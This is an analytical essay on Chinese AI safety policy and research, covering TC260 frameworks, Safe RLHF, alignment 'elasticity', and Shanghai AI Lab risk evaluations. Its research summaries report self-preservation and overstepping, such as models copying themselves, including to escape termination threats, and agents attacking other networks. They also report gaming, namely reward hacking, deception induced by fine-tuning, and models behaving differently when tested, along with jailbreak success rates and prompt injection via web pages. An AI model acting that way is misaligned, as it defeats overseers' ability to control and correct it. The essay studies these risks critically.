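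In July 2026, Xi Jinping referred to *shikong* (loss of control) in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, although he had raised it for future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. She thinks one possible sign of such concern is that he distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may suggest worry about flaws in the models themselves. But TC260's framework uses the same words as headings, so Xi, or whoever drafted the speech, may only have been following the official classification.

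Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives a more practical explanation in the same DigiChina forum. While Chinese models lagged, officials in Beijing could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications instead. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

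Later statements went further. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). The article did not call for slowing down, and some may read it as only the journal's own view. When several American AI leaders had proposed a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, a view consistent with both the warning and the dismissal.

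### Forty-four documents in two languages

Reading documents in their original language avoids relying on a translator's choices. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* with 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They extracted 430 passages line by line and sorted them into types of risk and types of governance, using a modified version of AGORA's categories. They then rated the overlap between the two countries in each category as strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if there was some shared understanding but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

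| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

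On dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about chemical weapons on both sides, but documents can name the same danger and pose different problems. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI framed the problem as how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could find on the internet. CAICT's benchmark put hazardous chemicals under content security, in a subcategory for violations of law that also included gambling and pornography.

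These approaches can produce opposite results for the same model. A model that repeats a paragraph about a toxic compound from a school textbook fails a test for forbidden content, although it has given an attacker almost no help. Another model might refuse every question that names a toxic compound but still help a patient user plan an attack in harmless-sounding steps. It would pass the content test and fail the American one. Because the two countries disagree about what counts as failure, they have formulated different problems, by the tests for defining a problem set out earlier. CAICT later renamed the category "bottom lines/red lines", which may indicate that its view was changing.

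Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of them in American documents. They collected their material in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June, so the study doesn't cover any of the three versions of TC260's framework, which were all published later. Much of the American side of the comparison relies on the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded.

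The two sets of documents also come from different kinds of sources. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones, while the US executive branch supplied 161. The study therefore largely compares Chinese corporate white papers with Biden administration documents. The authors checked uncertain cases as a group, and two of them graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often the two graders agreed before discussion, so readers can't tell how reliable the distinction between "moderate" and "strong" overlap is.

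The study's eight types of risk also do not include politically unacceptable content. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that Chinese evaluations concentrate more on politically sensitive material than on capabilities relevant to national security. But this difference cannot lower any grade because the study has no category for it, so the table makes the two countries look somewhat closer than they are.

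### Censorship and compliance, or one field instead of two

Many Western readers suspect that AI safety, understood as *anquan*, means censorship and compliance. The best evidence for this comes from Chinese testers. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT wrote that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT and the company Ant Group also tested R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found sensitive categories in 6% of its reasoning processes and called this a new type of "content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A researcher worried about deception would search the same reasoning for signs that the model was hiding its intentions.

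The law also gives content more weight. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that providers of services that could mobilise the public must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the CAC. But China does not require regular red-teaming of the most capable models, and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government, according to an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan that ChinAI summarises. This approach relies heavily on good conduct for a country with nearly 1,000 large language models, a Bloomberg Intelligence figure cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

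However, compliance does not always mean censorship. When a CAC official, Wang Zhiwei, discussed gaps in compliance testing in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), his examples were contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails, all of which would worry a security engineer in any country.

The case for the broad word is strongest with agents. Suppose an agent with a legitimate task breaks its rules and attacks another company's computers to finish it. In English, this is a safety failure, because the agent pursued its goal in a way nobody wanted, and also a security incident, because it broke into a network. Different teams may investigate the two. TC260 describes the case as one risk and attributes it to a combination of weak limits on the model's behaviour, weak isolation and weak monitoring.

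Chinese authorities handled a real case in much the same way in early 2026, when the agent software OpenClaw spread rapidly through the country. According to AI Safety in China, the national emergency response centre issued a single warning about hidden instructions on web pages, malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and agents that misunderstand what the user wants. The first three are familiar problems in security engineering, and the last is one that alignment researchers study.

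CAICT's tests of 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu likewise covered both faulty code and malicious code. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two models high-risk. These are substantial findings about misuse that don't involve political content.

Reports from 2026 on Chinese laboratories also count against the view that *anquan* means only censorship. In September and October, AI Safety in China covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by agents, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model, and limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi. Thirteen Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in February. But the same industry is pursuing what TC260's preface warns about. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief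 AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

In both the official documents and the laboratories' work, *anquan* means more than censorship. It is more accurate to say that China's compulsory rules and regular published tests deal mostly with content and present-day security, while work on loss of control depends largely on voluntary guidance. TC260's plans follow the same order of priorities. In March 2026, it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who asked the group to anticipate frontier risks. The vice-chairs include officials from a police research institute and two information-security bodies. TC260's published priorities for the year, as AI Safety in China lists them, were classifying applications, assessing companies'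 security capabilities, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails and data protection.

A term as broad as *anquan* is most harmful when evaluators reduce it to a single score. A model can refuse every forbidden political question and still resist being switched off, and an overall *anquan* score would hide that resistance. Concordia AI scores the risks separately for the frontier models it monitors. AI Safety in China reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated.

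## Chinese research on problems first posed in the West

Scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gets harder when a system knows more than the people who check it. In March 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, proposed that people judge a critique of such a system's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, this was often easier and more accurate than judging the answer, though current models struggled to critique their own work in the same way. The researchers proposed a new solution to a problem others had already defined. In four other projects from Beijing and Shanghai, it is less clear how much of the problem came from earlier work.

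### A limit on harm instead of a trade-off

Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) want answers that are helpful and harmless, but these aims often conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but doesn't help its users. Researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, had reported the conflict by 2022. One remedy was to give each answer a helpfulness score, subtract a harm score multiplied by a fixed weight, and use the result as the reward in training.

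*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023), proposed a different remedy, which was to have crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In ordinary RLHF, a crowdworker picks the better of two answers and has to weigh help against harm in making that choice. Dai's crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer wins the first ranking and a refusal wins the second. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall judgement.

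The team used the two sets of rankings to train two models. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model scores harm, with zero as the boundary, so a positive cost marks an answer as harmful. The team could then state the goal of training as a constrained optimisation. Write θ for the chatbot's adjustable parameters, R(θ) for the average reward of its answers and C(θ) for their average cost:

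> maximise R(θ) subject to C(θ) + d ≤ 0

The researchers choose d, and a larger d forces the average cost lower. They solved the problem with the Lagrangian method, a standard technique that turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ:

> minimise over θ and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −R(θ) + λ × (C(θ) + d)

While the chatbot exceeds the limit, training raises λ, which gives harm more weight. Once the chatbot is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance.

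Dai and colleagues tried this on Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the team's own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the answers more helpful. The team also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights advanced one aim but set back the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight. All the tests used single questions and answers, not longer conversations.

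Dai and colleagues drew most of their approach from existing work. RLHF and the two competing aims came from earlier Western research, and the team credits a 2017 paper by Chow and others with the constrained objective. But combining these elements changed what counts as an acceptable solution. With a fixed weight, a chatbot can make up for extra harm by being more helpful, whereas with a limit, its average harm must stay within that limit however helpful it is. A chatbot could therefore be acceptable under one standard but not the other, so the team did change the formulation, if modestly.

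Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to require every answer to be harmless, but they found this impractical to enforce and limited the average harmfulness of answers instead. The weakness is that a chatbot can satisfy this constraint and still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

Later researchers adopted the formulation and tightened it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds directly on Safe RLHF but criticizes it for giving no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to interactions with no fixed length and proves that training converges. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which appeared in November, requires every version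 of the model that researchers run during training to respect the limits, including versions they try out only to collect feedback. This connects Safe RLHF to safe exploration, another of the five problems from 2016. The three papers are good evidence that specialists in constrained reinforcement learning now start from the Peking University formulation, but not that any large developer trains its chatbots this way.

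### Why alignment comes undone

By 2024, several teams had found that a little further training, even on harmless data, could weaken a model's refusals. Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University, several of whom had worked on Safe RLHF, tried to explain why in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They suggest that when someone trains an aligned model further, it tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training. They call this property elasticity.

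In this argument, a language model acts as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly by giving short codes to likely continuations and long codes to unlikely ones. If the model gives the next item a probability p, the ideal code is −log₂ p bits long, so a continuation with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Ordinary training minimises the total length of these codes, so learning to predict a dataset and learning to compress it are the same task.

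A model of limited size has to compress its pre-training data and its alignment data together. In the combined data, each dataset counts in proportion to its size, and the alignment data is tiny. Suppose that the pre-training data is k times larger, and that somebody adds a small third dataset, which represents the further training. Compression of both original datasets gets worse. Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor:

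> rate of loss on the alignment data = k × rate of loss on the pre-training data

If k is 10,000, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the softer spring, which represents the alignment data, stretches much further.

The proof assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few items make up most of the total, and Ji and colleagues call this the main theoretical limitation. The proof also treats the model as if it learned all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the order may matter.

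The experiments test two predictions. The first, "resistance", is that a model moves back towards its earlier behaviour more easily than it moves away from it. The team fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards produced a lower training loss, meaning a better fit to the target text, in all 27 comparisons. The widest gap was 0.2268 going backwards against 0.3229 going forwards, and the narrowest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions use different target texts, so part of the gap may only mean that earlier versions write more predictable prose.

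The second prediction, "rebound", is more surprising. The team trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster, until the decline levelled off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. Rebound grew with size across Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with the amount of pre-training data in TinyLlama. All these models are very small by current standards. Ji and colleagues could not afford to follow elasticity through the whole of pre-training and alignment, and they do not establish how it scales.

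### Systems that copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself. By 2024, OpenAI and Google were testing their models for this ability, because a system that can copy itself is harder to switch off. Both companies reported the lowest level of risk. Four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai disputed this assessment in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024). They used the companies' question and most of their method. Their main change was to the software around the model, which they designed to prompt the model to plan further ahead and reason in smaller steps.

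A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate, working copy of itself with no human help after the initial instruction. Pan and colleagues chose two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. A copy of a model that runs only on its owner's servers would stop when the owner switched them off. Llama succeeded in five trials out of ten and Qwen in nine, and neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault. With only ten trials, five successes are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

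A second Fudan study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves and reported that more capable models were better at it. The paper again contrasts its findings with the low risk that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported for their own models.

The obvious criticism is that the researchers told the systems to replicate. Pan and colleagues can reply that OpenAI's own description of the critical risk was self-replication "with minimal human instruction", and that their instruction was one sentence long. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of whether the systems can replicate, but not of whether they would do so unprompted. In the scenario where a system copied itself to survive a shutdown, the command to do so came from code standing in for a human attacker, so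 the model did not decide to save itself.

The test setup also made the task easier. The researchers had supplied suitable hardware and given the system access to its own files, and nobody was trying to stop it. Outside a laboratory, a system would have to find computing power, pay for it and keep its access. The British government's AI Security Institute tests these skills separately. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The Fudan studies therefore show that ordinary open models could do an important part of the task earlier than the companies' reports suggested, but "surpassed the red line" overstates this result.

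Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, then tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes two scenarios from their 2025 paper, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. An agent faces a sudden surge in demand in one and reduced computing resources in the other. Copying itself might help in either case, but nobody suggests it. More than half of 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. This problem differs from Fudan's because a model that can copy itself but never does so unasked would fail only the Fudan test.

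### Thresholds, from Shanghai

Several AI companies publish safety policies that name dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the American evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. Two are non-Western (Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates), and none is in mainland China. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of the same type.

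In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and developers whose models approach one should add safeguards and oversight. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line in biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. To decide where a model stands, evaluators consider its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that would enable the threat.

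Little in the Shanghai framework was new. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which appeared five months earlier under almost the same name, has four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The Shanghai framework's six stages cover nearly the same ground. Both may draw on safety-critical industries, which have managed risk this way for decades. The Shanghai framework differs mostly in who is supposed to use it. An ordinary policy binds the company that wrote it, but Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI offered theirs as a model for other developers rather than writing it for a company of their own.

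Shanghai AI Lab also tests models against its thresholds. Its first report on these tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, self-replication, and collusion between agents. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the lower yellow line for deception and self-replication, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

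The next major update, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, that were available by the end of January 2026. It revises the tests for five of the seven risks and includes a scenario in which a system faces repeated threats of termination and might copy itself to escape. The findings on the other four revised risks were mixed:

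| Risk | What the evaluators tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty | Models solved easy and medium puzzles, but failed those that needed long planning and rarely recovered from a mistake |
| Persuasion | Whether a model can change another model's opinions | Reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones; a new training method cut the shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% |
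| Deception | Fine-tuning on data that contains a few flawed examples | A share of 1–5% was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Agents that add to their own memory and tools | Agents still hacked rewards and reused unsafe tools; safety reminders gave only superficial protection |

The finding on cyberattacks now looks outdated, given the break-outs from test environments that TC260 cited in September. Results from Concordia AI's separate monitoring platform also cast doubt on it. AI Safety in China reported in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

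The problem in the last row of the table, which Liu and colleagues call "misevolution", is the most original. An agent can pass every test before release and become unsafe afterwards, because it learns bad shortcuts from its own experience or builds a faulty tool and keeps using it. The idea is not wholly new, since reward hacking and distributional shift cover parts of it. But here the cause is what the agent learns and builds after release rather than the developer's training, so evaluating the agent at release would not be enough.

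Evidence that outsiders have adopted the framework is thin. According to a Tsinghua University web page, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the 2025 evaluation report (listed there under Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), but the page names none of them. Zhang and colleagues, affiliated with institutions including Tsinghua, Fudan, Oxford and Williams College in the United States, cite the framework while urging Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory. They also mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks without publishing the results. If the reports are accurate, at least one leading Chinese developer takes the same risks seriously, though it could as easily have drawn on American policies as on the Shanghai framework. Other Chinese evaluations, such as Tong, Zhao and colleagues' *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), from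 several Beijing institutes, are less than a year old and have had little time to spread.

A bigger change to the problem came in November 2026, when Concordia AI and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, published a companion framework for models that anyone can download. Safety policies usually assume that the developer can monitor how people use a model, restrict access or withdraw it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) identify where each stage of risk management depends on that control and propose substitutes. They keep the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, but want evaluations to give warning earlier because a developer cannot take back a downloaded model. They also add a fourth consideration, society's resilience. A model that would be acceptable behind a monitored service may therefore be unacceptable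 as a download. This reformulates the problem in a way that suits an industry built on open models.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. The Fudan experiments are at least a reason to doubt this conclusion. Pan and colleagues used open models because copies of them can keep running without the developer's servers, while a closed model would first have to steal its own parameters. The omission is defensible if systems rarely try to replicate unasked, but the results from Shanghai AI Lab's own researchers make that harder to assume.

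### Elasticity as the hard case

A team can reformulate a problem without solving it especially well. In April 2025, Alibaba described its safety methods, which AI Safety in China found similar to those of Western companies. The methods include red-teaming, an improved version of an input filter from Meta, and constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by written principles. Chinese law changed the problem more than any technical advance did, because Alibaba chose its training data to fit Chinese regulations and its filters block content that breaks them. An answer that a Western company would accept can therefore fail Alibaba's checks.

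The elasticity paper is the opposite case, strong research on a problem that others had already noticed. There is a good argument that Ji and colleagues explained a known fault without changing how the problem was formulated. Earlier researchers already counted it as a failure when a little fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards. The paper's theorem and experiments would make just as much sense if its opening used that earlier description of the problem.

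But an explanation can rule out solutions. If alignment were fragile because developers used too few examples, they could add more, yet in the rebound experiments, models trained on more safe examples lost their safe behavior faster. If the cause is the imbalance between pre-training and alignment data, developers need to either clean the pre-training data, which Ji and colleagues consider effective but too expensive, or find methods that change the model more deeply. The paper also defines elasticity by whether a dataset much smaller than the alignment data can undo the alignment. If two chatbots refuse exactly the same requests, but one reverts after 100 bad examples and the other after 100,000, an ordinary benchmark gives them the same score, while a test based on this definition can tell them apart.

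The second argument is better, but it depends on the causal claim, and the evidence for that comes from small models and a theorem with strong assumptions. If the claim holds for large models, developers who treat safety training as a final step are working on the wrong stage. Otherwise, the research is still a careful study of a problem first posed by others.

Other researchers could also accept the explanation but draw a different conclusion. In 2025, a team at South China University of Technology published a defence that aims to make a model useless to anyone who removes its alignment, rather than to make the alignment last. According to Concordia AI, the model learns to answer a dangerous request with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks for a bomb. An attacker who trains this habit away also damages the model's ability to follow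 instructions. The defence fails by the standard of elasticity because the alignment can still be removed, but it meets the team's own standard because the resulting model is no use for building bombs.

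## Chinese proposals to restate the problem

Two Chinese groups argue that AI safety researchers are asking the wrong question. At Shanghai AI Lab, Zhou Bowen and colleagues want developers to judge a system's safety relative to its capability, and to build safety in instead of adding it later. In Beijing, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and colleagues argue that people cannot keep a machine much more intelligent than they are safe by imposing human values on it from outside.

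### Capability and safety on two axes

Zhou first presented the AI-45° Law at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The written version, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), followed that December. Yang and colleagues argue that AI capability and safety should improve at the same rate, which gives a 45-degree line when one is plotted against the other. Despite its name, the law is a recommendation, and it allows some deviation. Yang and colleagues think that AI has fallen far below the line because developers wait for a model to show a weakness and then patch it, and they call the result "crippled AI".

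The red lines lie in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues took them from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. They present the yellow line, the early warning, as an extension of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy.

The law does change what counts as failure. If a much more capable model scores 70 on a safety test, the same as its predecessor, the test shows no loss of safety, but under the law the new model is a step in the wrong direction. Anthropic's policy already required more safeguards for more capable models, so the law mainly adds that safety should keep pace with capability continuously, not only when a model reaches a threshold.

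The 45-degree angle is meaningless without units. Scoring the safety test out of 200 instead of 100 would turn the same progress into a line at about 63 degrees. Yang and colleagues give no units and leave empirical validation to later work.

Under the law, too much caution is also a mistake. A later paper from the laboratory warns that a path above the line may hold back innovation unnecessarily. Someone who wants to pause AI development until safety research catches up would not object to being above the line. The law is closer to the position of Premier Li Qiang, who called for a balance between development and safety at the 2025 conference.

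To put the law into practice, Yang and colleagues propose three layers of methods, modelled on the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, an American computer scientist. On Pearl's lowest rung, a reasoner notices what goes with what. On the next, it predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes, and on the top one it works out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. The corresponding layers are:

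- **Approximate alignment.** The model learns from examples of good answers.
- **Intervention.** People can inspect, correct and steer the model's reasoning.
- **Reflection.** The model considers what would have followed from a different choice, and corrects itself.

The analogy fails at the second layer. A reasoner on Pearl's second rung understands interventions, but in the second layer people intervene on the model, which need not understand anything about causes. The classification of reinforcement learning from human feedback has also changed. Yang and colleagues put it in the second layer, but the laboratory's 2025 paper moved it down to the first level of a new five-level scale.

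### Making AI safe or making safe AI

*R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides safety research into two approaches. In "Make AI Safe", developers build a model and then make it safer with fine-tuning, red-teaming and filters. In "Make Safe AI", they make safety part of the system's design.

The slogan appeared before the paper, as the title of a podcast interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, soon after the Bletchley summit of November 2023 (London Futurists' *Don't try to make AI safe*). In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell describes his research as a search for "provably safe" general-purpose AI. Sun and colleagues list three Western-led proposals as earlier attempts to make safe AI: guaranteed safe AI, which would require a proof that a system meets a specification; Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it; and Tool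 AI, which would have no goals of its own.

Sun and colleagues object that these designs struggle in open-ended environments, where nobody can foresee every danger. They propose "safe-by-coevolution", in which a system's defences keep learning from attacks, as an immune system learns from infections. They want both resistance to known threats and resilience, the ability to recover from unforeseen ones and adapt. One model would respond quickly while a slower one checked its reasoning. A "safety wind tunnel" would attack both in simulation, and the fast model would gradually absorb what the slow one had learned.

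The argument for lasting safety has the form of a mathematical induction. Write S(n) for the statement that version n of the system is within its safety margin:

> S(0) is true, and if S(n) is true then S(n + 1) is true; therefore every version is safe.

The conclusion follows only if the step from one version to the next never fails. Adversarial training and testing can make failure unlikely, but they don't prove it impossible. If each upgrade had an independent 99% chance of staying within the margin, 100 upgrades in a row would have only about a 37% chance of doing so.

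Sun and colleagues therefore add a procedure for failures. When a system crosses a red line, its development stops, and its developers set a new margin and rebuild from a checkpoint they can verify. This helps only if people survive the failure and still control the system. Sun and colleagues concede that a single failure of advanced AI could be irreversible, whereas living things can tolerate individual failures. The wind tunnel is meant to make the dangerous failures happen in simulation, but TC260's latest framework cites models that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

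A defender of guaranteed designs could reply that coevolution gives up the guarantee where it matters most. However, Sun and colleagues do not reject proofs, since the highest of their five safety levels is a system that can verify its own guarantees. Shanghai AI Lab also has a project on formally verifying code that AI agents write. Safe-by-coevolution is therefore mostly a new solution to the same problem that Russell and others posed.

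Sun and colleagues disagree more deeply with the designers of Tool AI about goals. Tool AI avoids danger by keeping a system from forming its own goals. Sun and colleagues accept that intelligence, the power to act and self-chosen goals are dangerous in combination, but they think advanced systems should form such goals under continual supervision, because stable, safe goals would guide the systems in situations nobody had planned for. This changes what counts as an acceptable solution, since a system with no goals of its own would satisfy the designers of Tool AI but lack something Sun and colleagues consider necessary.

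### What SafeWork-R1 achieved

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that the laboratory built to put the law into practice. The developers started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, and trained it in four stages:

1. It learned from worked examples to reason at length before answering.
2. Reinforcement learning improved its general abilities, and then its safety, values and general abilities together. The developers chose this order because models tended to forget safety training when they went on to harder tasks.
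3. Further training rewarded shorter reasoning, since a model can write harmful things while it reasons even if its final answer is safe.
4. It learned to search for information and to report how confident it was.

Three other models, called verifiers, scored its answers for safety, values and knowledge. The knowledge verifier penalised lucky guesses, which are correct answers that the model could not give consistently. In the fourth stage, the developers used the Lagrangian method from Safe RLHF to balance accuracy against reliability.

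| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average on four safety benchmarks | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Average on five general benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Following instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Harmless responses to attacks over several turns | 60.6 | 90.2 |
| Answers that were wrong but confident, in search tasks (lower is better) | 43 | 8 |

These results count against the view that safety training must make a model less capable. GPT-4.1, the best of the rival models on the safety benchmarks, averaged 84.1%. But instruction following fell by 11.4 points, more than the average gain on the general benchmarks, though the developers describe this as no significant drop.

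The attack results need more caution because the laboratory's own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training, judged whether responses were harmless. A model trained on a verifier's rewards may learn to exploit the verifier's errors, which is a form of reward hacking. The developers read some of the conversations and found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful. The average on the four safety benchmarks is less affected by this weakness because those tests came from outside the training process.

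The averages also show that a model's position relative to the 45-degree line means little without agreed units. The unmodified Qwen model scored slightly higher on safety than on general ability, so it was already above the line on these benchmarks. Sun and colleagues used other benchmarks to show leading models far below the line.

SafeWork-R1 is also hard to classify as "safe AI" in the laboratory's own sense. The developers took a finished model from another company, fine-tuned it and added a system that steers its answers as it writes them. Sun and colleagues assign these methods to "Make AI Safe". Training that changes how the model reasons, and does not just filter its output, would not set SafeWork-R1 apart, because ordinary alignment training does this too. The "safe AI" label is also doubtful because the elasticity research at Peking University suggests that behaviour learned late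 in training is comparatively easy to undo.

The laboratory's latest attempt, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to continual improvement by automating the search for better safety training. In each round, a set of attack programs finds prompts that make the model respond unsafely. The system then tests combinations of attack data and existing alignment methods in small experiments, and trains the most promising ones at full scale. It keeps the version with the largest gain in safety, provided it still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The system measures lost ability against the original model, so small losses cannot build up unnoticed from round to round.

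Across four models, the average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns, fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, the best commercial model in the comparison, 56.69% of attacks succeeded. Zheng and colleagues had kept X-Teaming out of training, so the result is good evidence that the defence extends to attacks it was not trained on. However, nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded, and researchers had known about X-Teaming since 2025, so it is a weak test of whether the defence can withstand attacks that no one has foreseen. The procedure improves a given model's safety and keeps its capability from falling, but it does not make the two advance together.

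### Who has taken up the Shanghai proposals

Some Chinese institutions have supported the law. Concordia AI reports that in 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at China's main economic planning agency, singled it out as a leading domestic example of thinking on frontier safety. The laboratory's joint risk management framework with Concordia AI uses the law's yellow and red lines. According to a Tsinghua University web page, the law also "guided" the first version of the evaluations that Liu and colleagues later updated. But the framework and the evaluations show adoption by the laboratory's own staff and a partner, and the framework would work just as well without the 45-degree line.

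Chinese companies seem to have changed less. In mid-2026, Zhou complained in the internet regulator's magazine that they still build models first and add guardrails later (Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026)). His complaint suggests that the industry had not adopted his approach.

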